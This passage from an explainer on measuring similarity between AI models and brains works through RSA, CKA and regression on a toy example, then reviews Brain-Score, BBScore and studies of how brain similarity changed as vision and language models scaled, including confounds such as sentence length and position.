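| Animal neuron (spikes per second) | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Size neuron (spikes per second) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Network A, animal unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network A, size unit | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Network B, animal unit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For each system, we measure the distance between its responses to each pair of images. In this example, we use straight-line distance. The responses to the dog and the car differ by 40 on one neuron and 20 on the other, so they are √(40² + 20²) ≈ 44.7 apart.

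| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Bus and car | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Dog and bus | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 44.7 | 5.1 | 1 |
| Cat and bus | 44.7 | 5.1 | 1 |

Each column holds the contents of a representational dissimilarity matrix. The RSA score is the correlation between the brain's column and a network's, which is −0.32 for Network A and 0.98 for Network B. Real studies have many more pairs. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021) showed 24 people in an fMRI scanner 62 images, which make 1,891 pairs. Studies also often measure dissimilarity as one minus the correlation between two response patterns, instead of as straight-line distance.

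Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative. Let X be the network's table and Y the brain's, after subtracting each column's average from that column. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means squaring every entry of a matrix, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The entries of YᵀX show how strongly each neuron varies with each unit across the images. The denominator adjusts for how much the units and neurons vary in the first place, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

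For Network A, the animal unit and animal neuron contribute 40² to the numerator, the size unit and size neuron contribute 100², and the mismatched pairs contribute nothing, for a total of 11,600. Dividing this by the denominator, 25.02 × 1,649, gives a CKA of 0.28. Network B scores 0.97. Williams points out that researchers often treat RSA and CKA as separate tools, although they become formally equivalent once RSA also subtracts averages in a similar way.

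CKA can be badly misleading when there are few stimuli and many units. With thousands of units, even random responses to different images tend to be about equally far apart. The responses of two unrelated systems can then seem to be arranged in the same way, which pushes CKA towards 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA and notes that several studies using CKA to compare networks with brains, or to make networks more brain-like, don't specify that they used the debiased version.

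### Why the rankings differ

Linear regression ranks our two networks in the opposite order. It predicts the animal and size neurons perfectly from Network A by multiplying the animal unit by 40 and the size unit by 4. It can predict only the animal neuron from Network B.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression (average correlation) | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| RSA | −0.32 | 0.98 |
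| Linear CKA | 0.28 | 0.97 |

Network A contains everything needed to reconstruct the brain's responses but gives size too much weight. Network B lacks one of the brain's features but gets the main division right. More generally, according to Williams, a high regression score means one system carries the information needed to reconstruct the other, whereas a high geometric score means both organise the information in the same way.

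Storrs and colleagues describe networks like A as having "the right features in the wrong proportions". To test how much the proportions matter, they reweighted the features of nine networks before applying RSA, then measured the match on images and people not used to set the weights. Reweighting improved the match with human IT by 124%, and the nine networks then did equally well. Without reweighting, differences in the networks' RSA scores may partly reflect how much weight each network gives to features they all have.

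We can describe a similarity measure by the changes to a network that leave its score the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, classifies measures partly in this way. Such changes include shuffling the units and rotation, which mixes units together without changing the distances between images. For example, we could rotate Network A by replacing its two activations with (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and (a₂ − a₁)/√2. Neither new unit stands for "animal" or "size" alone, but the network's regression, RSA and CKA scores stay exactly the same.

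| Measure | Shuffling units | Rotation | Scaling all units equally | Scaling one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression without a penalty | ignores | ignores | ignores | ignores |
| RSA with straight-line distances | ignores | ignores | ignores | detects |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | ignores | detects |
| One-to-one matching by correlation | ignores | detects | ignores | ignores |

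One-to-one matching pairs each neuron with a single unit. For Network A, the average correlation falls from 1.00 to 0.59 after the rotation, so matching is the right choice when it matters what each unit does.

The scores in the table can change with the details of each method. Ridge regression's penalty makes it somewhat sensitive to the scale of individual units, and RSA with correlation distances can detect some rotations. Regression also predicts the brain's activity from the network's, not the reverse, so adding a thousand irrelevant units to Network A would leave its unpenalised regression score at 1.00 if there were enough images to fit the weights. The same change could drastically alter its RSA and CKA scores.

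None of these measures examines how the units are wired together. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that RSA and CKA were never meant to show that two systems have the same circuits, so a high score does not by itself show that they share a mechanism.

### How much the measures disagree in practice

Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, compared how 69 metrics ranked 80 vision networks from Brain-Score. The average correlation between rankings was only 0.198, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Some neural and behavioural scores were negatively correlated. But the metrics used different data as well as different formulas. Some compared networks with recordings from visual area V1, others with recordings from area IT, and others with human behaviour, so a network could reasonably do well on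 one metric and badly on another.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) applies different similarity measures to the same recordings. On two sets of electrode recordings from monkeys, the choice of measure changed which of several recurrent networks scored as most similar to the brain. It even changed whether the networks scored as more similar to the recordings than altered versions of the recordings did.

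Höfling and colleagues found that linear regression and RSA gave different results about how much networks could still improve. With linear regression, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as other people's brain activity did in almost every visual area. RSA showed no sign that networks had reached this limit. Researchers who used only regression might therefore conclude that they could learn nothing more from the benchmark, whereas with only RSA they would keep working on it.

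*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) applied RSA, CKA and a third geometric measure, Procrustes, to 27 representations. All three ranked them alike, but much of the agreement came from the large gap between trained models and simple controls. Among the trained models, CKA moved some up the ranking and others down. Choices within each method, such as which distance RSA uses and how it compares the two lists of distances, mattered more than the choice of method.

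That effect can be large. In our four-image example, correlating the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves raises Network A's RSA score from −0.32 to 0.50. Rank correlations are also coarse when there are few images. With four images and no ties, the score can only change in steps of 0.057, so two networks' scores are either equal or at least 0.057 apart.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that the choice of measure should matter less for networks that solve hard tasks. They consider two networks that solve a sufficiently hard task with no more units than they need. They prove that if two neighbouring layers in one network each match their counterparts in the other up to a linear map, the individual units in the earlier layer must match too. This is because each unit applies a nonlinear function, such as turning negative numbers into zero. If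 the units didn't match, this function would distort the two networks' activity differently, and a linear map could no longer relate them in the next layer. The result limits how different two good solutions can be, but a brain may well have more units than it needs, as many large networks do.

There is little consensus on the right method, according to *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), which proposes choosing one by comparing animals with each other. Researchers would look for the kind of map that best relates one animal's brain activity to another's, then use the same kind to compare networks with brains. Williams and *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) both recommend reporting several measures instead of ranking models on one leaderboard. That seems sensible, since a result that holds under both regression and RSA is much harder to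 dismiss as a product of the measure used.

### How Brain-Score combines its tests

The original Brain-Score was the average of a network's neural predictivity for V4, its neural predictivity for IT, and its similarity to human behaviour. The neural data came from the 2,560-image experiment, which also included 88 recording sites in V4.

For the behavioural data, 1,472 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk saw an image for 100 milliseconds and then chose which of two objects, such as a dog or a bear, it had shown. The benchmark uses 240 of these images and measures how hard it is for people to choose correctly between the object in each image and each wrong answer. To get the same measurements from a network, researchers train a simple classifier on its activations for other images. The score is the correlation between the two patterns of difficulty, corrected for noise. A network that never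 made a mistake would not get a perfect score, because people make mistakes.

Brain-Score later added more tests. *Scaling Laws* lists public benchmarks based on 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2, recorded while monkeys viewed 315 images of textures. According to *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022), a competition that ended in March 2022 used 33 benchmarks. Some of these compared how properties were distributed across single neurons and across the network's units, instead of predicting responses to particular images. MIT Quest, which helps develop the platform, says that version 2.0 added language models and the platform now has dozens of datasets.

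Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2020) explain the rules in *Integrative Benchmarking to Advance Neurally Mechanistic Models of Human Intelligence*. A model must take images as input, attempt the same tasks as the animals or people, and specify in advance which of its layers correspond to which brain areas. Each benchmark combines a dataset with instructions for repeating the experiment on a model and a fixed scoring formula. Anyone can run the public benchmarks on their own computer, but the rest run only through the website. Keeping some data private makes it harder to tune a model to the test.

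Averaging also creates a problem, because a component that varies much more between models than the others largely determines the ranking. Ahlert and colleagues found that behavioural scores explained 95.25% of the variance in Brain-Score's overall score, while neural scores explained only 33.33%. (The percentages overlap because the two kinds of score are related.) The two top-ranked models came only 71st and 75th on neural scores. The ranking correlated at 0.92 with the original when the researchers put every metric on the same scale before averaging, but at only 0.47 when they averaged each model's ranks instead. A high overall position on Brain-Score at that time was therefore weak evidence of similarity to neural recordings.

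### BBScore and other newer tools

Stanford's BBScore leaves more of the choices to the user. Kazemian and Jedoui Al-Karkari presented it to a class on neural networks and neuroscience in February 2026 (*BBScore*). The user picks a model, a layer, a benchmark and a metric, then runs the comparison with a single command. BBScore includes more than 60 pretrained models and 21 metrics, among them ridge regression (the default), RSA and one-to-one matching.

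BBScore also draws on larger and more varied data than the original Brain-Score. One dataset contains the macaque recordings by Papale and colleagues, which BBScore can divide into time bins as short as 10 milliseconds. Others contain fMRI recordings of people looking at photographs, watching short videos or listening to about six hours of stories. For the photographs, BBScore sets a minimum signal-to-noise ratio for each voxel (a small block of brain tissue), which helps avoid the unstable corrections that very noisy data produce. Some benchmarks predict one monkey's brain activity from the other's, so students can see how well a real brain does on the same test.

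This flexibility makes it easy to check whether a result holds for other layers or metrics, but also to try many combinations and report only the most favorable one. Brain-Score's fixed benchmarks make such selective reporting harder.

Meta's *NeuralBench* (2026) tests AI models that take brain recordings as input, for tasks such as decoding and clinical prediction. Its scores measure how well a model performs these tasks, not how similar the model is to a brain. In the first results, on EEG, large pretrained models did only slightly better than models built for each task.

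## How similarity to the brain has changed as AI improved

If networks became more like the brain whenever they became more capable, a similarity score could also measure progress in AI. For several years, vision networks seemed to follow this pattern. Almost all the evidence on what has happened since comes from brain recordings rather than general ideas about how brains work.

### The early link in vision

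In their 2014 experiment, Yamins and colleagues chose small networks in three ways. They drew 2,016 designs at random, found 2,043 by searching for accuracy at naming objects, and found 1,876 by searching for designs that predicted IT responses well. The designs had one to three layers and differed in 57 settings, such as the threshold at which a unit becomes active. Accuracy correlated with neural predictivity at 0.55 even among the random designs, compared with 0.78 among those chosen for accuracy. Accuracy was a much better guide to neural predictivity than any single setting.

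This suggested an easy way to model the brain. Making a network better at recognising objects should also make it more similar to IT. The larger network the team built next fitted this pattern. The team chose its design using pictures of entirely different objects on different backgrounds, yet it matched people's performance on the test images. Each of its four layers also predicted IT better than the one before.

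Engineers were meanwhile competing on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. A network's ImageNet accuracy is usually how often its first choice of label is correct. When Schrimpf and colleagues launched Brain-Score in 2018, they found that more accurate networks still tended to score higher, but the link weakened once accuracy reached about 70%. DenseNet-169, CORnet-S and ResNet-101 had the highest Brain-Scores. Some smaller networks scored higher than many of the most accurate ones.

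A weaker correlation is not very surprising, because networks with accuracies between 70% and 80% differ less from one another than networks with accuracies between 20% and 80%. A narrower range can weaken a correlation even if the underlying relationship stays the same, but it can't explain a correlation that turns negative.

### From a weaker link to a negative one

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, reported such a reversal on three benchmarks. The first used Brain-Score's recordings from macaque IT. Neural predictivity rose with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 70%, where networks explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses, and then fell. The trend lines follow the networks that best predicted neural responses at each level of accuracy, so typical networks could show a different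 trend.

Anyone can submit a network to Brain-Score under a pseudonym, which makes it hard to work out why some networks score better than others. So for their second benchmark, the researchers took hundreds of networks from TIMM, a public library covering a decade of computer vision. They compared these networks with new recordings from the back part of IT, made while monkeys looked at different points in natural images. They also measured the networks' accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one picture.

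Of these networks, 111 (30%) were as accurate as people and four, all from a family called EVA, were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched IT only as well as MobileNetV3, a much less accurate network from 2019.

The researchers then looked for design choices associated with a better match to the brain. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy or more training data tended to match better. Among the more accurate ones, nothing the researchers examined made a significant difference, including the number of layers, the number of parameters (weights and constants), and whether a network was convolutional or a transformer.

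The third benchmark used data from an online game called ClickMe rather than brain recordings. Players highlighted the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object. The researchers compared maps of these highlights with maps of the pixels that most influenced each network's decision. A network trained to resist adversarial examples matched people best, accounting for about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks matched people much less closely.

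Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks recognise objects in ways that primates don't. Some rely on background textures or even watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the same parts of an image as people, the networks also became better at predicting activity in IT, so accurate networks can probably avoid the decline. But the training used people's clicks, so the result is not evidence that training on neural recordings would have the same effect.

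A smaller study tested AlexNet, the convolutional network whose success in 2012 set off the modern boom in deep learning. *Ventral Stream Responses to Inanimate Objects are Equally Aligned with AlexNet (2012)* (Torres Diaz and Alvarez, 2025) used fMRI recordings of ten people looking at 72 objects on white backgrounds. It compared AlexNet with the networks that led Brain-Score in April 2025, both overall and for individual visual areas. It also included DINOv2, a large vision model that learned from images without labels.

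No newer network was more similar than AlexNet to any of the three brain regions tested, and AlexNet was significantly more similar in most comparisons. The regions ranged from early visual cortex to the front of the occipito-temporal cortex, which includes areas for recognising objects. In the frontmost region, every network's similarity was well below the noise ceiling.

The choice of measure probably matters. Torres Diaz and Alvarez used RSA without reweighting the networks' features, whereas many of the Brain-Score rankings they drew on come from regression, which does reweight them. A modern network with the right features in the wrong proportions could therefore rank highly on Brain-Score and still score below AlexNet in their comparison.

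The choice of pictures may matter too. The difference between living and non-living things accounts for more of the variation in these brain areas than anything else, but the 72 pictures showed only inanimate objects. The researchers point out that AlexNet has no such lead on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a much larger collection of fMRI recordings whose photographs include living and non-living things. Their result is good evidence that newer networks have not improved on fine distinctions between objects, at least by this measure, but weaker evidence about vision in general.

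### A plateau under controlled training

Networks from a public library differ in many ways at once. For *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks from scratch so that they could vary size and training data separately. They then fitted curves to the Brain-Score results:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 · C^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 · C^(−0.06)

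Here C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The neural score covers V1, V2, V4 and IT. The behavioural score measures whether a network confuses the same objects that primates do. Sample values from the two curves show how differently the scores change with C.

| Operations used in training | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
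| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The first hundredfold increase in computation adds 0.07 to the neural score, and the second adds only 0.03. The behavioural score keeps rising and could in theory become perfect, but reaching even 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, far more than anyone has used to train a network. The curve also may not hold that far beyond the networks tested.

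More data helped more than larger networks. When the researchers increased only the size of the network, the neural score levelled off at 0.44. When they increased the training set, the score levelled off at 0.46 for ImageNet and 0.48 for EcoSet, a collection whose categories better reflect the objects people encounter and care about. They estimated that the best use of ten times as much computation would be to train a network twice the size on about five times as many images.

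Architecture mattered mainly at the start. Before any training, fully convolutional networks already matched the brain fairly well, while vision transformers started lower and needed more data to catch up. With enough data, all of them reached similar scores. Removing the labels also made little difference to the plateau. Self-supervised networks learn from the images themselves, for example by learning to produce similar activations for two altered copies of the same photograph. When trained on ImageNet, these networks also improved in behaviour while their neural scores flattened.

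Brain-Score corrects for noise, so a plateau at 0.48 means the networks don't predict a lot of the repeatable brain activity. Gokce and Schrimpf found a plateau where Linsley and colleagues found a decline, probably in part because they tested different networks. Most of Gokce and Schrimpf's 600 networks learned from ImageNet or EcoSet alone, whereas the TIMM library that Linsley and colleagues used includes networks that first trained on enormous collections of images from the web.

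### Where similarity still improves

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues at Meta and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris found that bigger networks, longer training and better-chosen images all make vision models more similar to the brain. They trained versions of DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer, and used the models' activations to predict fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four.

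The gains from size were consistent but small:

| Parameters | Average correlation with fMRI responses |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A network fifty times larger therefore predicted brain activity about 11% better. The comparison leaves out the largest network, which had 7 billion parameters and a different training schedule. Its average was 0.09, lower than any in the table. All these averages are low partly because they include many parts of the brain that respond only weakly to pictures. The 7-billion-parameter network reached 0.45 for the best-predicted voxel.

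Training made a larger difference. Before training, the average score for the largest network was 0.03. It reached half of its final value after about 2% of the training. Scores for early visual areas such as V1 approached their final values first, and those for areas at the front of the brain took much longer.

To test the effect of the training images, Raugel and colleagues trained three identical networks on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the one trained on photographs was the most brain-like, even in V1.

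These results differ from those of the earlier studies partly because the researchers examined different brain areas. Larger networks were more similar to the brain mostly in frontal areas, which are outside the ventral stream and so were not covered by the recordings that Gokce and Schrimpf used. Network size made much less difference in V1 and V2.

The training data may matter more than size. In *Real-World Unsupervised Models Generalize to Predict Brain Responses to Out-of-Distribution Stimuli*, a 2026 conference paper, Chenggang Chen and colleagues report that networks trained without labels on real-world data predicted responses in human visual and auditory cortex significantly better than networks trained with labels. They attribute the advantage to the kind of data, since neither architecture nor dataset size accounted for it. MIT Quest lists the paper among the research that uses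 Brain-Score.

These networks also predicted brain responses when the training data differed greatly from the test data. A network trained only on Mandarin speech accurately predicted brain responses to English. Another, trained on video from cameras worn on infants' heads, predicted adults' brain responses to carefully selected pictures of objects.

O'Doherty (2025) found that networks trained on infant video were better models of the visual cortex in two-month-old babies, but not in adults. She also notes that training on such video lowers a network's performance. If so, a developer could make a network more like a baby's brain while making it less capable.

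### Reconciling the vision results

Linsley and colleagues found that no self-supervised method had led to better models of primate vision, which seems to contradict Chen and colleagues. The last stage of training could explain some of the conflict. Every TIMM network that Linsley and colleagues tested had a final round of training on ImageNet labels, including those that had started without labels. That could have removed much of the difference that Chen and colleagues measured. ImageNet is also a curated collection, so the self-supervised networks in *Scaling Laws* were never trained on anything like the view from a child's head.

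The choice of test images can also change the result. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) recorded IT responses in seven macaques to 8,233 natural images. They fitted encoding models to some of the images and tested them on others that differed in properties such as contrast, hue or saturation. In the worst case, the models kept only 20% of their usual performance. The ranking of the networks also changed drastically from one kind of difference to another. In a similar test with fMRI, Gifford (2025) found that networks trained on labelled tasks explained responses to synthetic images less well than their self-supervised counterparts.

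The relationship between accuracy and similarity to the brain may depend on the images used to measure it, so it is risky to generalize from any one trend. For instance, Brain-Score's images for inferior temporal cortex (IT) show objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, which might put a network that relies on context at a disadvantage. The Natural Scenes Dataset instead shows objects in their usual surroundings.

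One explanation fits most of the results. Vision networks became more like the brain when they first learned to recognise objects, and they can still become more like it when their training data looks more like what people and animals see. Much of the later rise in accuracy came from larger networks and huge collections of web images, which did little to increase similarity to the brain. The AlexNet study fits this explanation less well, because AlexNet learned from ordinary labelled ImageNet photographs and was still at least as similar to the brain as its successors.

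### Language models and the next word

Studies of language follow the same basic method, except that people listen to a story in an fMRI scanner and a language model processes the transcript. Language models of the GPT type learn by predicting the next word in a text. (Strictly, they predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

Schrimpf et al. (2021) found that language models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted brain responses better. Many researchers took this as a sign that the brain understands language partly by guessing what comes next. The finding also implied that similarity to the brain would keep increasing as language models improved.

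At first, AI seemed to become more similar to the brain as it improved. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023. One of these, by Antonello and colleagues, found that a model's ability to predict brain activity grew with the logarithm of its size. This means that going from 1 to 2 billion parameters brings the same gain as going from 10 to 20 billion, so each further gain of the same size requires adding more parameters. Two other teams found that larger models fitted the brain better.

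However, larger models have an advantage that may have nothing to do with language. They usually represent each word with more numbers, which gives the encoding model more values from which to predict brain activity. Lin and colleagues controlled for this by comparing each trained model with an untrained one of the same shape. The benefit of size then shrank, and in some cases larger models did worse.

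Training on more text also stops improving a model's fit to brain recordings early on. Hosseini and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on different amounts of text. After 100 million words, an amount they considered realistic for a child's development, the model fitted the recordings almost as well as models trained on billions of words. More training improved its next-word predictions but not its fit.

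López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that, on balance, the evidence supports larger and more capable models aligning more strongly with the brain. That conclusion seems too strong for the most capable models. The studies support it as models improve from poor to decent, but the results on training data and model width suggest that the pattern doesn't continue much further.

The evidence on later stages of training is mixed too. Developers often train a language model further to follow instructions, which makes it much more useful. Aw and colleagues found that this training improved the models' fit to brain activity by an average of 6% across 25 models. Gao and colleagues found no significant improvement once they controlled for model size.

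### Saturation near 3 billion parameters

In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest language model that could match larger ones at predicting brain activity. They tested Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on fMRI recordings of nine people listening to stories from the Moth Radio Hour.

Models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. In the Qwen family, the average difference between the 3-billion and 14-billion models was 0.000 on a scale corrected for noise. Both scored 0.07 higher than the 1.5-billion model. Models with around 1 billion parameters were particularly poor at predicting activity in brain areas that process meaning. With only nine listeners, the study could have been too small to detect a slight advantage for the largest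 models, but the gap below 3 billion was clear.

The researchers also compressed the models by storing their weights less precisely or by deleting the smallest ones. Most of these methods barely changed how well the models predicted brain recordings, even though compression made the models worse at tasks involving syntax, word forms and the links between sentences. One method, GPTQ, consistently reduced the accuracy of the predictions. Deleting up to a quarter of the weights had little effect on the predictions, but deleting half made them much worse, especially in small models.

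Compressing a model provides useful evidence because it changes the model's abilities without replacing the model. If brain similarity depended closely on linguistic skill, the models that lost linguistic skill when compressed should also have lost their similarity to the brain.

The experiment gave every model at most the 20 words before the current one, so a model able to follow a plot over several pages could not use that ability. The saturation point of 3 billion parameters therefore applies to short stretches of text. Longer passages might reveal differences between models, particularly in brain areas that follow a story over several minutes.

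### Testing prediction across languages

Two studies from 2026 used the same brain recordings to examine what the fit consists of. The recordings came from 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* for around an hour and a half in their native language (49 in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French). Because the studies share these recordings, a result found in both has not been confirmed twice independently.

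*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (Cui, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared six multilingual models with brain recordings. Models with 13 to 14 billion parameters did not consistently match the recordings better than models with about 7 billion. This result agrees with the plateau that Oota and colleagues found, and it comes from different listeners and two more languages.

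The researchers then found a core of parameters in each model that mattered in all three languages, and set the most important 1% of them to zero. This lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured brain activity by 60%. Removing parameters that mattered mainly for one language reduced the fit most clearly for native speakers of that language.

This shows that the fit depends on something the models learned, and that some of it is common to all three languages. But the damage was too severe to show that prediction is crucial. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, and a perplexity of 7 is like choosing among seven equally likely options. In one Qwen model it rose from 6.75 to nearly 3.8 million, which is worse than guessing at random from the whole vocabulary. Performance on tests of sentence structure also fell. Any of the lost abilities could have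 caused the drop in fit, and about 40% of the correlation remained even though next-word prediction had collapsed.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, tested prediction more directly. They used surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word, given its context)

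A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. A model that predicts well gives lower surprisal to the words that occur. Surprisal and neural predictivity did not change together from layer to layer in any of the three languages, as they should have if good prediction explained the fit to the brain.

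Yang and colleagues also tested some researchers' proposal that models resemble the brain because both compress language into a more compact form. They estimated how many independent dimensions each layer's activations use, and this number did not track how well the layer predicted brain activity either. The brain areas that the models predicted best stayed much the same from early layers to late ones, which counts against the idea that a model's layers correspond to successive stages of processing in the brain.

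In their simplest comparison, Yang and colleagues found that contextual models did not consistently predict brain activity better than FastText, an older method that ignores context. FastText gives each word one fixed list of numbers, so "dog" is the same in "guide dog" and "hot dog". The contextual models did explain some activity that FastText could not, but this comparison may still be the most damaging to prediction as a measure of similarity to the brain. Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the fit comes from stable information about word meaning that persists from one layer to the next.

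There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Most of the study's analysis used versions of BERT, an older and smaller kind of model that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The study checked whether the pattern across layers also held in models that predict the next word, but did not focus on them. It also averaged brain activity within 416 regions, which could hide differences between individual voxels. Several earlier studies found a clearer advantage for contextual models over fixed word lists.

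Merlin and Toneva, whose work López-Cardona and colleagues review, reached a compatible conclusion by another method. After they controlled for how well GPT-2 predicted the next word and for information about individual words, some of the model's fit to the brain's language areas remained. This suggests that next-word prediction and word meanings don't fully explain the similarity between models and the brain.

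The brain may still predict upcoming words. These studies concern why an encoding model works, and the reason a model matches brain activity could differ from the reason the brain predicts words. But the studies remove the main reason to expect that models will keep becoming more brain-like as they get better at predicting the next word.

### Consequences for evaluating AI

Among reasonably capable networks, similarity to cortex no longer tracks capability. Nobody could tell from IT scores alone whether EVA-02 or MobileNetV3 recognises objects better than people do, or from fMRI scores whether Qwen's 3-billion or 14-billion-parameter model is the better language model. A developer therefore can't treat a high score as evidence of progress, and a regulator can't assume that a highly capable system processes information as humans do.

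Researchers don't know how far the trend extends. The language models in the 2026 studies have at most 14 billion parameters, and researchers can examine the activations of every network discussed here. Companies don't usually release the activations of their most capable systems, so outside researchers can't fit encoding models to them. A company could do this itself fairly cheaply, since the fMRI recordings are already public.

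Now that similarity scores no longer track capability, one objection to them also no longer applies. When the scores rose and fell with accuracy, developers could learn little from them that they couldn't learn from a much easier accuracy test. The scores could now in principle provide new information, provided that they predict a property developers care about and can't easily measure in another way.

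Neural scores could be used to judge whether a network behaves like a human, but researchers can test that directly, without recording from a brain. In *Scaling Laws*, networks' mistakes became more like those of primates while their neural scores stayed flat. On ClickMe, the most accurate networks came to rely on different parts of the image from people. Neural scores alone would not have shown either trend. Neural recordings would be worth including in an evaluation if they could predict how a network will behave in situations that the behavioural tests leave out.

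## What a high similarity score does and does not show

When a network predicts how neurons in IT respond to new photographs, researchers often conclude that it recognises objects in the way IT does. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

- The network predicts the responses because it captures what the brain area is processing, and not something else that happens to vary with it.
- The network's activity contains little that the brain area's activity lacks.
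- A network that worked differently would get a lower score.
- Two systems with matching activity produce it by the same steps.

Each assumption has failed in at least one published test. Most of these tests use brain recordings rather than general ideas about how brains work.

### Letters, sounds and auditory cortex

Language models such as BERT and GPT-2 process only written text, not sound, but their activations predict activity in early auditory cortex, which handles the sounds of speech, when people listen to stories. *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics* (Oota, Çelik and colleagues, 2023) investigates why, using fMRI recordings of six people who both read and listened to the same stories.

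The scanner took one image about every two seconds. When the storyteller spoke quickly, each image covered more words, and therefore more letters and speech sounds. Auditory cortex responds to the sounds, while a text model's activations carry information about the letters. Because the number of letters and the number of sounds rise and fall together, an encoding model can predict auditory cortex responses from a text model that has no information about sound.

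To test this, the researchers used regression to predict each activation from a simple feature, such as the number of letters, and kept only what was left:

remaining activation = activation − activation predicted from the number of letters

They then fitted the encoding model again. With simple features of the text removed (the number of letters, the number of words and the variation in word length), the text models lost almost all of their fit to early auditory cortex. The number of letters had the largest effect. Removing it from BERT also reduced the model's fit to early visual cortex during reading by 80–100%, but its fit to later language areas by no more than 20%.

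The same kind of score therefore meant different things in different parts of the brain. After the researchers removed the simple features, the text models kept most of their fit to the language areas. Models trained on speech kept a considerable part of their fit to early auditory cortex, but their fit to the language areas fell to chance, a gap that brain-tuning is meant to close.

This method can remove only the features that researchers think to test. A score that survives it could still depend on some other confound.

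### Position, length and word meaning

In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined the three datasets that Schrimpf et al. (2021) had used to link next-word prediction to the brain. In one dataset, the best model, GPT2-XL, had seemed to explain all the variance not due to noise. Feghhi and colleagues focused on two fMRI experiments, one with nine people and one with six. Participants read short passages one sentence at a time, and the scanner took one image after each sentence.

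They first found a problem in earlier studies, which had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. Signals in fMRI change slowly, so images taken a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is reading. If the first, second and fourth sentences of a passage are in the training set, an encoding model can predict the response to the third just by identifying which passage it belongs to.

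To measure the size of this effect, the researchers built a set of features with no information about language. Each sentence's features resembled those of its neighbours in the same passage and had nothing in common with those of other passages. With random splits, these features predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did, and they accounted for 81.5% of the variance GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. When the researchers stopped dividing passages between the training and test data, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed (layer scores under the two splitting methods correlated at −0.93 and −0.76 in the two experiments).

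GPT2-XL also predicted brain activity fairly well with random weights. Feghhi and colleagues traced this to the number of words in each sentence and the sentence's position in the passage, which together accounted for 98.4% and 100% of the variance that the untrained network explained. The activations reflected sentence length because the researchers had added them up across all the words in a sentence, and one of the network's functions makes the average activation slightly positive. Longer sentences therefore have larger totals, even without training. Some researchers had taken the untrained network's performance as a sign that the transformer design is itself brain-like.

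They then repeated the analysis for the trained network, adding one kind of feature at a time. The table gives the share of GPT2-XL's explained variance that the simpler features also explain.

| Features included | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| + word meanings, ignoring context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| + the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
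| + sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

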